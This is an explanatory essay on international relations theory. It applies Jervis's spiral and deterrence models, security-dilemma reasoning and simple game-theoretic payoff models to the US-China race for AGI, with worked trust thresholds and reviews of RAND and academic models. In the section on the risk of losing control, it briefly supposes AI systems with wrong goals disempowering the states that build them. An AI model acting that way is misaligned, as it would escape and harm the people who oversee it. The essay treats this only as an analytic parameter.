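# The spiral model and the deterrence model applied to claims that AGI is decisive

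## The two models and the claim that AGI is decisive

In international relations, the spiral model and the deterrence model are two explanations of how rival states become hostile or go to war. According to the spiral model, threats and military build-ups frighten a rival that mainly wants to be safe, which makes it behave worse. According to the deterrence model, concessions and restraint lead to conflict because they convince an ambitious rival that it can safely take more. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

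Both models now bear on the competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Suppose the US government announces that AGI will decide who holds power in the world. China might back down because it thinks it cannot win, speed up because it fears what an American lead would bring, or dismiss the announcement as talk meant for American voters. The likely response depends a good deal on which model fits China, and people who agree on every fact about chips and software can still disagree about that.

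Jervis himself never fully settled which model fit the Cold War. In *How I Got Here*, Jervis (2020) recalled starting out with "a strong bias toward deterrence" and gaining sympathy for the spiral model as he read more history. More than forty years after the book, he wrote that his conclusions "remain fluid".

### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasted states with people inside a country, who can bar their windows or move to a better neighbourhood without alarming anyone except burglars. States seldom have such harmless options. No authority above them enforces promises, and a force that can defend can usually attack as well. The NonZero Newsletter quotes Jervis's summary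 from his 1976 book that states that arm for defence "get too much and too little". They get too much because they can now commit aggression, and too little because their neighbours arm in reply.

Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany started building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that with a superior fleet Germany could conquer Britain, but no British naval victory would bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was indeed a weapon against Britain, but German leaders knew, and the British often overlooked, that in any quarrel the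 British fleet could threaten Germany's colonies and trade, whether or not Britain intended it to.

### One mistake or two

A security dilemma can operate even between governments that see each other clearly. The spiral and deterrence models add misperception. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist whose course materials MIT publishes, concisely defines both in a handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, wrongly expecting it to behave better. The other state becomes angry or frightened, and either adopts wider aims or becomes more willing to fight for its existing ones. The first state concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two governments with only minor differences can end up at war this way, and the model's remedy is conciliation.

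In the deterrence model, the error begins when a state makes a concession, expecting gratitude or calm. The other side believes its threats extracted the concession, so it makes new demands backed by new threats. Eventually the conceding state changes course and warns that it will fight. The other side does not believe the warning and goes too far, and war follows. The model's remedy is to be unyielding from the start.

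The spiral model contains one misperception, the punisher's belief that punishment will work, while the deterrence model contains two: the appeaser's belief that concessions will work, and the appeased state's later belief that the appeaser is bluffing. Because of the second, if the deterrence model is right, a government cannot simply try restraint first and switch to firmness if that fails, since its threats are least credible when it switches.

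The Anglo-German rivalry before 1914 is the usual example of a spiral, with each side treating the other's precautions as evidence of bad intent. The usual example for the deterrence model is the appeasement of Hitler, in which Britain and France made concessions to a leader who wanted far more than he had declared. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight at all. Jervis recounts in *Deterrence and Perception* that even when Hitler did expect Britain and France to fight over Poland, he thought they would stop once it had fallen. Jervis suggests that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, might have done better to explain why he had abandoned appeasement and why Britain would resist even from a bleak military position, though Hitler might not have listened.

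Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, calls the spiral model the World War I model and the deterrence model the World War II model, but warns that they only approximate the wars that inspired them. He argues that the Second World War would have come even without the misjudgement of British resolve, because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. In 1914, the British may have read Germany correctly, since even a Germany that did not seek domination was a menace because of its power, restlessness and paranoia. British officials disagreed about German intentions at the time. Eyre Crowe wrote a famous memorandum on the subject and Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal, and Jervis thought the question still open some eighty years later.

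Jervis therefore held that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about a particular rival's intentions, and much less about which theory is right. A person can accept both mechanisms and still have to decide which kind of state they face.

He also cautions that mounting hostility does not by itself show that the spiral model is correct. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s and continued to rise through the American oil embargo of 1941 until the attack on Pearl Harbor, with many misperceptions along the way. But Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred war to letting Japan have it. The exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. American export controls and Chinese countermeasures could likewise be a spiral, or they could be showing the two governments how far apart their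 aims are.

The name "deterrence model" also causes trouble. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that readers often mistake it for deterrence theory in general, which says little about what the adversary is like. The deterrence model makes five specific assumptions:

- the adversary is highly expansionist;
- the two sides have few interests in common;
- the adversary understands that the defender only wants to keep what it has;
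- the adversary reads concessions as weakness;
- a retreat in one dispute damages the defender's credibility in others.

Someone can therefore want to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan and still reject the deterrence model of the AI competition. The third assumption requires Chinese leaders to know that American AI programmes are no threat to China if it refrains from aggression, and a public American promise of dominance makes that harder to believe.

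### Three types of spiral

Jervis left the workings of spirals rather loose, in Van Evera's view. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates them by cause.

The security dilemma produces the first type of spiral. A state knows that its measures threaten others and will probably provoke them, but sees no other way to be safe. The others respond as it expected. Van Evera calls this a tragedy, since nobody has misunderstood anything.

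A second type of spiral comes from an exaggerated belief that other states give in to threats. His examples of people who held this belief include Kaiser Wilhelm II, the American air force general Curtis LeMay and the Japanese leader Tojo. They expected other states to "bandwagon" (yield to the stronger party), but states more often "balance" against it. This spiral is a blunder because the state makes the threat deliberately but doesn't expect the hostile reaction.

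The third type is also a blunder, but here a state harms another's vital interest unintentionally, because it does not know the interest exists. In 1950, for example, the United States failed to see that China cared intensely about keeping American forces away from the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea. Van Evera's handout offers reasons why governments make this mistake. They think circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume the other side knows this. Flattering national histories also hide the grievances that others hold. The other side's hostility then looks to them like unprovoked malice, or like a bluff they should call.

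Van Evera prefers to reserve the term "spiral model" for the two blunders and to call a conflict without misperception a security-dilemma conflict. For AGI, which term applies depends on whether the technology would be decisive. If it would, an American programme threatens China whatever Washington intends, and a Chinese programme likewise threatens the United States. Clearing up misunderstandings would not remove that danger. If AGI would not be decisive, and governments race because they wrongly think it would be, better information might stop them.

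### When firmness works and when restraint does

Firmness here means threats, build-ups or denials, such as export controls on chips, meant to make a rival behave better. Restraint means holding back, conceding or offering talks, hoping the rival will do the same. Van Evera observes in his handout that each sometimes works and sometimes makes things worse, which gives four possible cases.

| | Restraint improves the rival's behaviour | Restraint worsens it |
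|---|---|---|
| Firmness improves the rival's behaviour | Both work | Firmness works and restraint backfires, as in the deterrence model |
| Firmness worsens it | Restraint works and firmness backfires, as in the spiral model | Neither works |

China policy may not fall into either of the two cases where the models disagree, though people who argue about it tend to assume that it does. If both approaches work, the choice depends on their costs and side effects. If neither works, a government would do better to protect itself than to try to change its rival's mind. The table also leaves out a rival that does not react at all, which would roughly describe China if it had already decided on its AI programme for domestic reasons.

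Van Evera asks several questions about the rival to tell the cases apart, most importantly whether it has large aims beyond those it declares. An aggressor with such aims usually knows it is an aggressor, assumes that everyone else knows too, and takes any concession as a sign of weakness.

But some aggressors do not know they are aggressors. Van Evera, with Wilhelm's Germany in mind, describes states that forget each act of aggression as soon as it is over. Punishing such a state confirms its belief that it is the victim, so restraint may be safer even though its aims are large. Firmness is safest against a rival that knows it is the aggressor.

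Legitimacy works in a similar way. Giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than giving in to a fair one, and so suggests a wider weakness. Again, the rival's own view of the claim matters. If Chinese leaders sincerely regard access to advanced chips as part of an ordinary right to develop, refusing them is riskier than if they privately thought the claim unjustified, even if American officials are right to reject it.

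The rival's strength matters because a strong state is more likely than a weak one to believe that its threats produced a concession. The thing conceded also matters if it is cumulative, meaning that it adds to the rival's power to take more. A state that gains such resources may widen its aims simply because it can now achieve more.

Two of these conditions can be judged without knowing what China's leaders think, and both count against concessions. China is strong, and advanced chips are a highly cumulative resource, since whoever has more of them can train more capable systems and run more copies. The remaining conditions concern aims, self-image and sincerity, for which evidence is much harder to get. Van Evera does not say how to weigh the conditions when they conflict, as they may well do with China.

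### What "decisive" means

People in this debate often conflate AGI with superintelligence, a more demanding concept that means AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A decisive-advantage claim is a public statement that the first state to build AGI or superintelligence will gain such a lead.

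The nuclear part of the definition is hard to meet. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes what would have to be true for superintelligence to give what it calls a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to increase suddenly, because if it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still credibly threaten to destroy an American city is not at anyone's mercy. And if rivals could see early where a project was heading, they could try to stop it by force or coercion before it succeeded.

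Katzke and Futerman doubt that AGI short of superintelligence fits this pattern. The gains might go to the state that spreads AGI most widely through its economy, which need not be the state that builds it first.

People outside government have made the claim with little hedging. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on superintelligence: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Official American statements have come close to making the same claim.

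The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by calling on Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission, which monitors the security side of trade with China for Congress, delivered its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, so that the project would receive national priority. It defines AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence. The recommendation gives no reason to think AGI would be decisive other than the implied comparison with the wartime project that built the atomic bomb.

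The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens even more bluntly. *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS, reproduces the first line: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." According to the next sentence, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. (The government's *AI Action Plan* web page has "security" in place of "military".) President Trump's preamble, quoted in Carvao (2025), adds that breakthroughs in AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power".

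Read strictly, none of these texts fully claims that AGI is decisive. The plan's opening is about AI in general, and the advantage it describes comes from size and wide use. Its model is the space race, which a country can lose and still carry on. The Commission names AGI and invokes the atomic bomb, but leaves readers to conclude that AGI would be decisive. Still, a foreign government has reason to read such texts less charitably than their drafters would. The word "dominance" is unlikely to reassure Beijing if it worries even allies. Vivek Chilukuri, a friendly commentator, notes in the CNAS edition a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology.

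### The price of coming second

The claim matters to both models for the same reason. It raises the price of coming second.

Jervis argued that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not. States can usually survive being exploited. When a friend worried that war would ruin the country, Adam Smith is supposed to have replied that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A country that can absorb losses can tolerate some cheating on an agreement, and when signs of danger are ambiguous it can wait to see what its rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not safely wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions, so it insisted on a right to interfere in its neighbours'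 affairs.

If the first state to build AGI can dictate terms to everyone else, then both governments are in Austria's position, and neither can safely wait to see what the other does before responding. American advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way about the Soviet Union, while their opponents thought the United States had enough margin to let the Soviets get ahead for a time.

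In the spiral model, the higher stakes add to China's fear. An American AI programme that might have looked like a commercial or prestige project now looks like preparation for domination, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival could rationally see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to its existence. In the deterrence model, the higher stakes make American restraint look reckless. Britain and France suffered badly for appeasement in the 1930s, but they were still able to fight afterwards. If an expansionist rival gained a decisive advantage, nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

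The claim can have these effects even if it is false. Jervis stressed that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the vulnerability they face. Chinese leaders might think that AGI will be useful but nowhere near decisive, and still worry about what U.S. leaders would do if they believed it would be decisive.

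## What each model predicts, worked through as a game

A simple game shows how the price of coming second affects the choice between restraint and racing. Suppose the United States and China each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back on AGI or race for it. Each government has a payoff for each of four outcomes:

- R, if both hold back;
- T, if it races while the rival holds back;
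- P, if both race;
- S, if it holds back while the rival races.

In an assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best but will race if it doubts the other, so R is the highest payoff and S the lowest. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is higher than R, and each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Jervis used both games in his 1978 article on the security dilemma. He called the assurance game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

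Officials sometimes reason this way without game theory. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. He never mentioned a fourth, that neither would build. He favoured building, because two railways would cancel each other out, whereas a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off. An argument for racing to AGI that considers only winning, losing and tying also omits R.

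### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be one government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good as racing when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the expected loss from racing against a rival that would have held back. The right side is the expected loss from holding back against a rival that races. In an assurance game, solving for p gives

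p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) derive the same threshold with rescaled payoffs. They trace the set-up to Jervis and credit the political scientist Andrew Kydd, among others, with turning it into a formal model.

The payoffs below are invented, and only the differences between them matter. The last column gives the lowest value of p at which holding back makes sense.

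| Situation | R | T | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Losing is catastrophic | 4 | 3 | 2 | −6 | 0.89 |
| Losing is catastrophic and winning alone beats mutual restraint | 4 | 5 | 2 | −6 | No level is enough |

Suppose each government is 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back. In the ordinary rivalry, that is enough for both to hold back. If a claim of decisive advantage then convinces both that losing would be catastrophic, both race. Neither is an expansionist state, meaning one with aims beyond its own safety, and neither has changed its opinion of the other. Jervis makes the same point about the hunters: a man who will starve if he doesn't eat that day is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

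The claim may also raise T, since a decisive lead is worth more than a commercial one. Once T reaches 5, racing is better even against a rival that is certain to hold back, and building trust no longer helps. This can happen even if a government doesn't want conquest, since it might value dominance only as a way to end its fears for good.

Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to understate both what it would gain by exploiting the other and what it would lose by being exploited. It should stress the benefits of mutual restraint and the costs of deadlock. A claim that AGI gives a decisive advantage does the reverse, because it implies a very high T and a very low S. Jervis also warns, and supporters of the deterrence model would agree, that if a state seems to have no choice but to cooperate, its rival can threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets more.

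Trust also has to be mutual. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, China could race even if it were certain that the United States wanted only safety. If China knew that the Americans distrusted it, it would expect them to race and would race in response.

Being able to watch the other side can reduce the trust needed for restraint, but errors can cancel that benefit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a game in which one side moves first and the other responds, sometimes mistaking restraint for aggression. If the chance of that mistake is 10 per cent, the first mover in the ordinary rivalry needs trust of only 0.56, because it knows the rival would notice a race and join it. When losing is catastrophic, the same error rate cancels the whole benefit, and the trust needed stays at 0.89. A decisive-advantage claim therefore makes trust harder and good monitoring more important.

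### The risk of losing control of AI

The game so far assumes that the winner of a race keeps control of what it builds. A risk of losing control lowers both T and P, because a state's own system may destroy or disempower it if it races. Suppose this risk subtracts 3 points from a state's payoff only if that state races. In the last row of the table, T drops from 5 to 2 and P from 2 to −1. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game again, and the trust needed is 0.71.

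But an AI powerful enough to overwhelm its maker would probably harm other countries too. If a state that held back while its rival raced also loses the 3 points, S drops to −9 and the trust needed is 0.80. Under this assumption, a larger risk still lowers the trust needed, but never to zero. A government that is sure its rival will race cannot avoid the accident by holding back, so it may as well try to win.

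Both governments also have to believe in the risk. If Chinese leaders think the cost is 3 and American leaders think it is zero, the Americans are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and the Chinese have good reason to expect them to race.

### The rival that each model describes

In the spiral model, the rival is a security seeker playing an assurance game. It arms because it is afraid, and it would accept mutual restraint if it trusted the other side. Restraint by the other side can raise that trust above the threshold for cooperation, and firmness that looks like racing can push it below.

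The deterrence model requires a rival that would like to exploit restraint (its T is higher than its R) but would rather back down than face a contest (its S is higher than its P). These are the payoffs of the game called Chicken. An expansionist state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, though the more obvious candidate, does not fit the model. It races whatever anyone else does, so neither firmness nor restraint can improve its behaviour in a single round.

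In Chicken, the effect of trust is reversed. With payoffs of R = 4, T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, the rival holds back only if it thinks the other side has at most a 0.5 chance of holding back. Reassuring the rival that the other side will hold back therefore leads it to race, while convincing it that the other side will certainly race leads it to hold back. Jervis notes that this is why players of Chicken try to look irrevocably committed.

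Firmness can therefore work on an expansionist China only if Washington can make a mutual race worse for Beijing than conceding. Jervis thought that if a state could not do this, coercion would probably fail and might also convince the other side that the state was aggressive. Claiming that AGI gives a decisive advantage makes this harder, because conceding then looks like permanent subjection. The best reply for the deterrence side is that China might expect to lose the race anyway. Conceding would then leave it little worse off than losing and save it the expense of racing, but the United States would need a lead that Beijing saw as unbeatable.

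### What a build-up reveals

All this takes p as given, but governments have to estimate it from what their rivals do. Suppose American analysts put the chance that China is expansionist at 0.3. They believe that in normal times an expansionist state would build up its AI programme with probability 0.9, and a security seeker with probability 0.3. They then observe a build-up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that China is expansionist becomes

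(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

Now suppose the build-up came after an American decisive-advantage claim that frightened security seekers too. They would build up with probability 0.85, and expansionists with probability 0.95. The correct estimate is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.88 ≈ 0.32.

The build-up is now almost worthless as evidence, since nearly any state would have reacted that way. Analysts who overlook the fear their own government caused will still put the probability that China is not a security seeker at 0.56, when the correct estimate is 0.32. This is the misperception the spiral model describes, and it can change policy. Suppose the two governments later consider a pause, with the payoffs of the ordinary rivalry, and that China will keep to it if and only if it is a security seeker. The probability that China will comply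 is 0.68 on the correct estimate, just above the 0.67 the United States needs to agree to the pause, but only 0.44 on the mistaken one, so the mistake leads the United States to race.

Jervis gives an example of the mistake from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. If only an aggressor could be alarmed by the treaty, any Soviet alarm would count as proof of aggression.

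Analysts can also be unsure how frightened the other side is. If they give even odds that the claim scared Chinese leaders or left them unmoved, the estimate is about 0.41. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Kydd modeled an arms race in which each state is unsure of both the other's aims and how much the other fears it. He found that build-ups can increase fear even when both states are rational and unbiased. Spirals therefore don't require a blunder like Acheson's, though blunders make them worse.

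A frightening claim spoils the evidence from restraint as well. On the normal figures, there is a 52 per cent chance that China does not build up, and seeing this lowers the estimate that it is expansionist from 0.3 to 0.06. After the claim, there is only a 12 per cent chance of seeing such restraint, and it lowers the estimate only to about 0.13. (A few expansionists hold back in either case, but far fewer security seekers do after the claim.)

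### Rebuilding trust

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that security seekers who have fallen out can still reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states will take more risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. The concession must be large enough that an expansionist state would not fake it, but small enough that a nervous security seeker would dare to make it.

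In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the participants at random and gave each one either assurance-game payoffs ("benign") or prisoner's dilemma payoffs ("hostile"). Participants knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). They played a first round at varying stakes, saw what their partner did, and then played again.

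Cooperative first moves were more reliable signs of good intent when the stakes were higher. Benign players made under 60 per cent of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Benign pairs did best at middling stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts, but they cooperated much less often than it predicts. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at middling stakes, where reassurance should have worked best. Students playing for a dollar are a poor model of national leaders, but they had clear rules and known odds, which no government has, and most benign pairs still failed to cooperate when initial trust was low.

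Researchers disagree about how common such tragic conflicts are. Kydd concluded in later work that spirals between two security seekers probably make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree with this for his one-shot model, but show that it can fail when the game repeats. Two security seekers eventually learn to trust each other if both can see when one of them has misread a move. But if misreadings are private, so that a state does not know its restraint looked like aggression, the two can get stuck in permanent conflict even when misreadings are very rare. Secret AI projects seem likely to produce private misreadings.

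### Three models of an AGI race

Three publications have applied games like these to AGI or superintelligence, and they reach different answers.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game. They assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that states understand this and put survival first, and they argue that a race would endanger everyone in it. In their payoff table, which lists the column player first, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, the trust needed to hold back is 1/9, or about 0.11, so a government would hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

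An example in the same paper instead supports building. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state focused on survival would build. On those figures, the United States would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too, whereas the threshold in the table is 11 per cent. Both are consistent with an assurance game, but losing is barely worse than a mutual race in the table and as bad as extinction in the example. The example seems closer to the paper's premise about survival.

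Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use variables for the payoffs in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their model assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

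The expected gain from accelerating against a slower rival is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. The trust needed in the coordination game is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

Suppose the prize gap, A − B, is 8 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 2. If c is 1, no amount of trust is enough. If c is 3, the trust needed is 0.67, and if c is 10, it is 0.20. If a decisive-advantage claim then doubles the prize gap to 16, the gain from accelerating rises to 4, and with c at 3 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

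Two of the model's assumptions limit its use here. First, B is positive, so the country that comes second still benefits from AGI, but people who call AGI decisive don't describe losing that way. Second, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks and rewards, so the model can't represent the misreadings that separate the spiral model from the deterrence model. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as one thing future work could add.

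They also analyse a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Restraint can last if both countries threaten to accelerate permanently once either one does. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when steady development gives both countries higher payoffs before AGI arrives than a mutual race would. Each country must also be able to detect when the other accelerates. If AGI seems close, the threat deters less, because a country that cheats may win before its rival can punish it. The condition on interim payoffs may also fail, because faster development often brings better products and more revenue sooner.

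*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, also from RAND) presents the third model, which is the gloomiest at first. It starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI breakthroughs. Each makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which game theorists usually expect to help. Prospects improve only when Root adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. These risks can create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

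In all three models, the result depends mostly on the choice of payoffs. Cooperation looks feasible if racing is very dangerous for everyone, and hopeless if winning is worth more than the danger. None of the models measures what either government believes about the prize or the danger, and a claim that AGI is decisive is an attempt to influence those beliefs.

### What to look for in China's behaviour

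The two models predict different Chinese reactions to American moves, but some reactions are easy to misread. If China speeds up after new export controls, that fits the spiral model only if it would otherwise have gone more slowly. A China with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would have been speeding up anyway. If China slows down, the controls may have deprived it of chips without changing what it wants. Useful evidence would show both that China changed course and why its leaders did so.

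| American move | If the spiral model fits | If the deterrence model fits | If China follows its own course |
|---|---|---|---|
| New controls or threats | China adds resources or retaliates, and its internal debates cite fear of the United States | China drops demands or offers terms once it believes the threat | Plans stay on their earlier path, apart from adjustments to shortages |
| A public decisive-advantage claim | Leaders who had other priorities for AI turn towards AGI | China seeks a deal if it thinks it cannot win, and otherwise tries to win first | Officials treat the claim as American domestic politics |
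| Restraint or an offer of talks | China reciprocates, perhaps slowly and in small steps | China takes the benefit, gives little back and asks for more | China talks or declines, with no change in its programme |
| Firmness after a period of restraint | Trust falls and China resumes its build-up | China doubts the threat and pushes further | Little changes |

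## The case that calling AGI decisive starts a spiral

Warnings that talk of an AI race could help cause one predate ChatGPT by several years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the narrative had some basis, since research groups were already competing for scarce talent and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. Russian president Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reported that this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals, and argued that thinking in terms of an arms race meant misjudging the risks of AI and adding new ones.

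Later writers applied the warning to superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. China is not now racing to superintelligence.
2. China would see an American bid for a decisive advantage as a threat to its survival.
3. China would respond by racing, or by sabotaging or attacking the American project.
4. Washington would read the response as proof that it was right to race.

Katzke and Futerman give the fullest defence of the second and third premises. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) are the sources for the first premise. None of these writers argues for the fourth at length. As the names suggest, a few people wrote much of this literature, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it might seem.

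### Is China already racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing to AGI if the aim of getting there first drives most of its decisions about frontier AI. By that standard, a country can spend heavily on AI without racing. In 2025 they thought no AGI race had begun. Governments were investing fairly little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

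Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI strategy, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step that would probably fall short of AGI, and the government was concentrating on spreading AI through the economy.

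This evidence has limits. A government that wanted to hide a race would also avoid talking about it, and a company that trails its rivals may release its models to win users. Much of the evidence dates from 2025, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Someone could also accept all the evidence and still think that China will eventually race, whatever Americans say. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no country is certain to race, and that American conduct affects the odds. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, so their case depends on China's choice still being open.

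### Why an American bid would frighten China

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would be decisive and China's leaders know it, an American project to build it threatens China's survival because it threatens China's nuclear deterrent.

In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the temptation to strike first by favouring weapons that could survive an attack. Chinese strategists' related idea of "asymmetric strategic stability" depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. Superintelligence could end that vulnerability for one side only. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the same argument, describes Chinese planners as facing a choice between permanent subordination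 and military action.

Most of this concerns building superintelligence rather than talking about it, but a rival can learn from the talk what a project is for. A large data centre might serve chatbots, medical research or weapons design. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the predominance America had after the Soviet collapse. A Chinese official who has read that has less reason to assume that an American data centre is for chatbots or medical research.

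Chinese leaders might not believe that AGI is decisive. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Katzke and Futerman reply that if America's rivals do not take superintelligence seriously, they are not racing to build it, so the United States has no reason to race either. That is a good answer to advocates of racing, but it undermines the argument for a spiral, because a claim that Beijing ignores does no harm unless Chinese leaders fear what Americans who believe it might do.

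A better reply is that disbelief may not last. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that officials in Beijing certainly knew of the decisive-advantage narrative but had probably not thought through its implications. If they came to take superintelligence seriously, they would start to see a plan in American statements that had looked like hype.

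This reply also eases a conflict between the first two premises. The more Beijing doubts that AGI is near, the less an American claim about AGI should alarm it. The premises are easiest to reconcile if Chinese leaders change their minds later. In that case, their reaction would be delayed, so China's apparent calm in 2025 neither confirms nor refutes the argument.

Sceptics can also point out that many of these claims come from companies, which do not set national policy. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged in December 2024 that the case for racing to superintelligence had not yet much influenced American military and industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead. Officials have since moved closer to the companies' language, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*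 describes how the technology industry had promoted such language in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

American actions have been less consistent. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than the Biden administration had been, and more interested in keeping American technology dominant worldwide. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, including by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that superintelligence would decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy advanced chips. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington's loud statements about AI reflect a wish to dominate the market.

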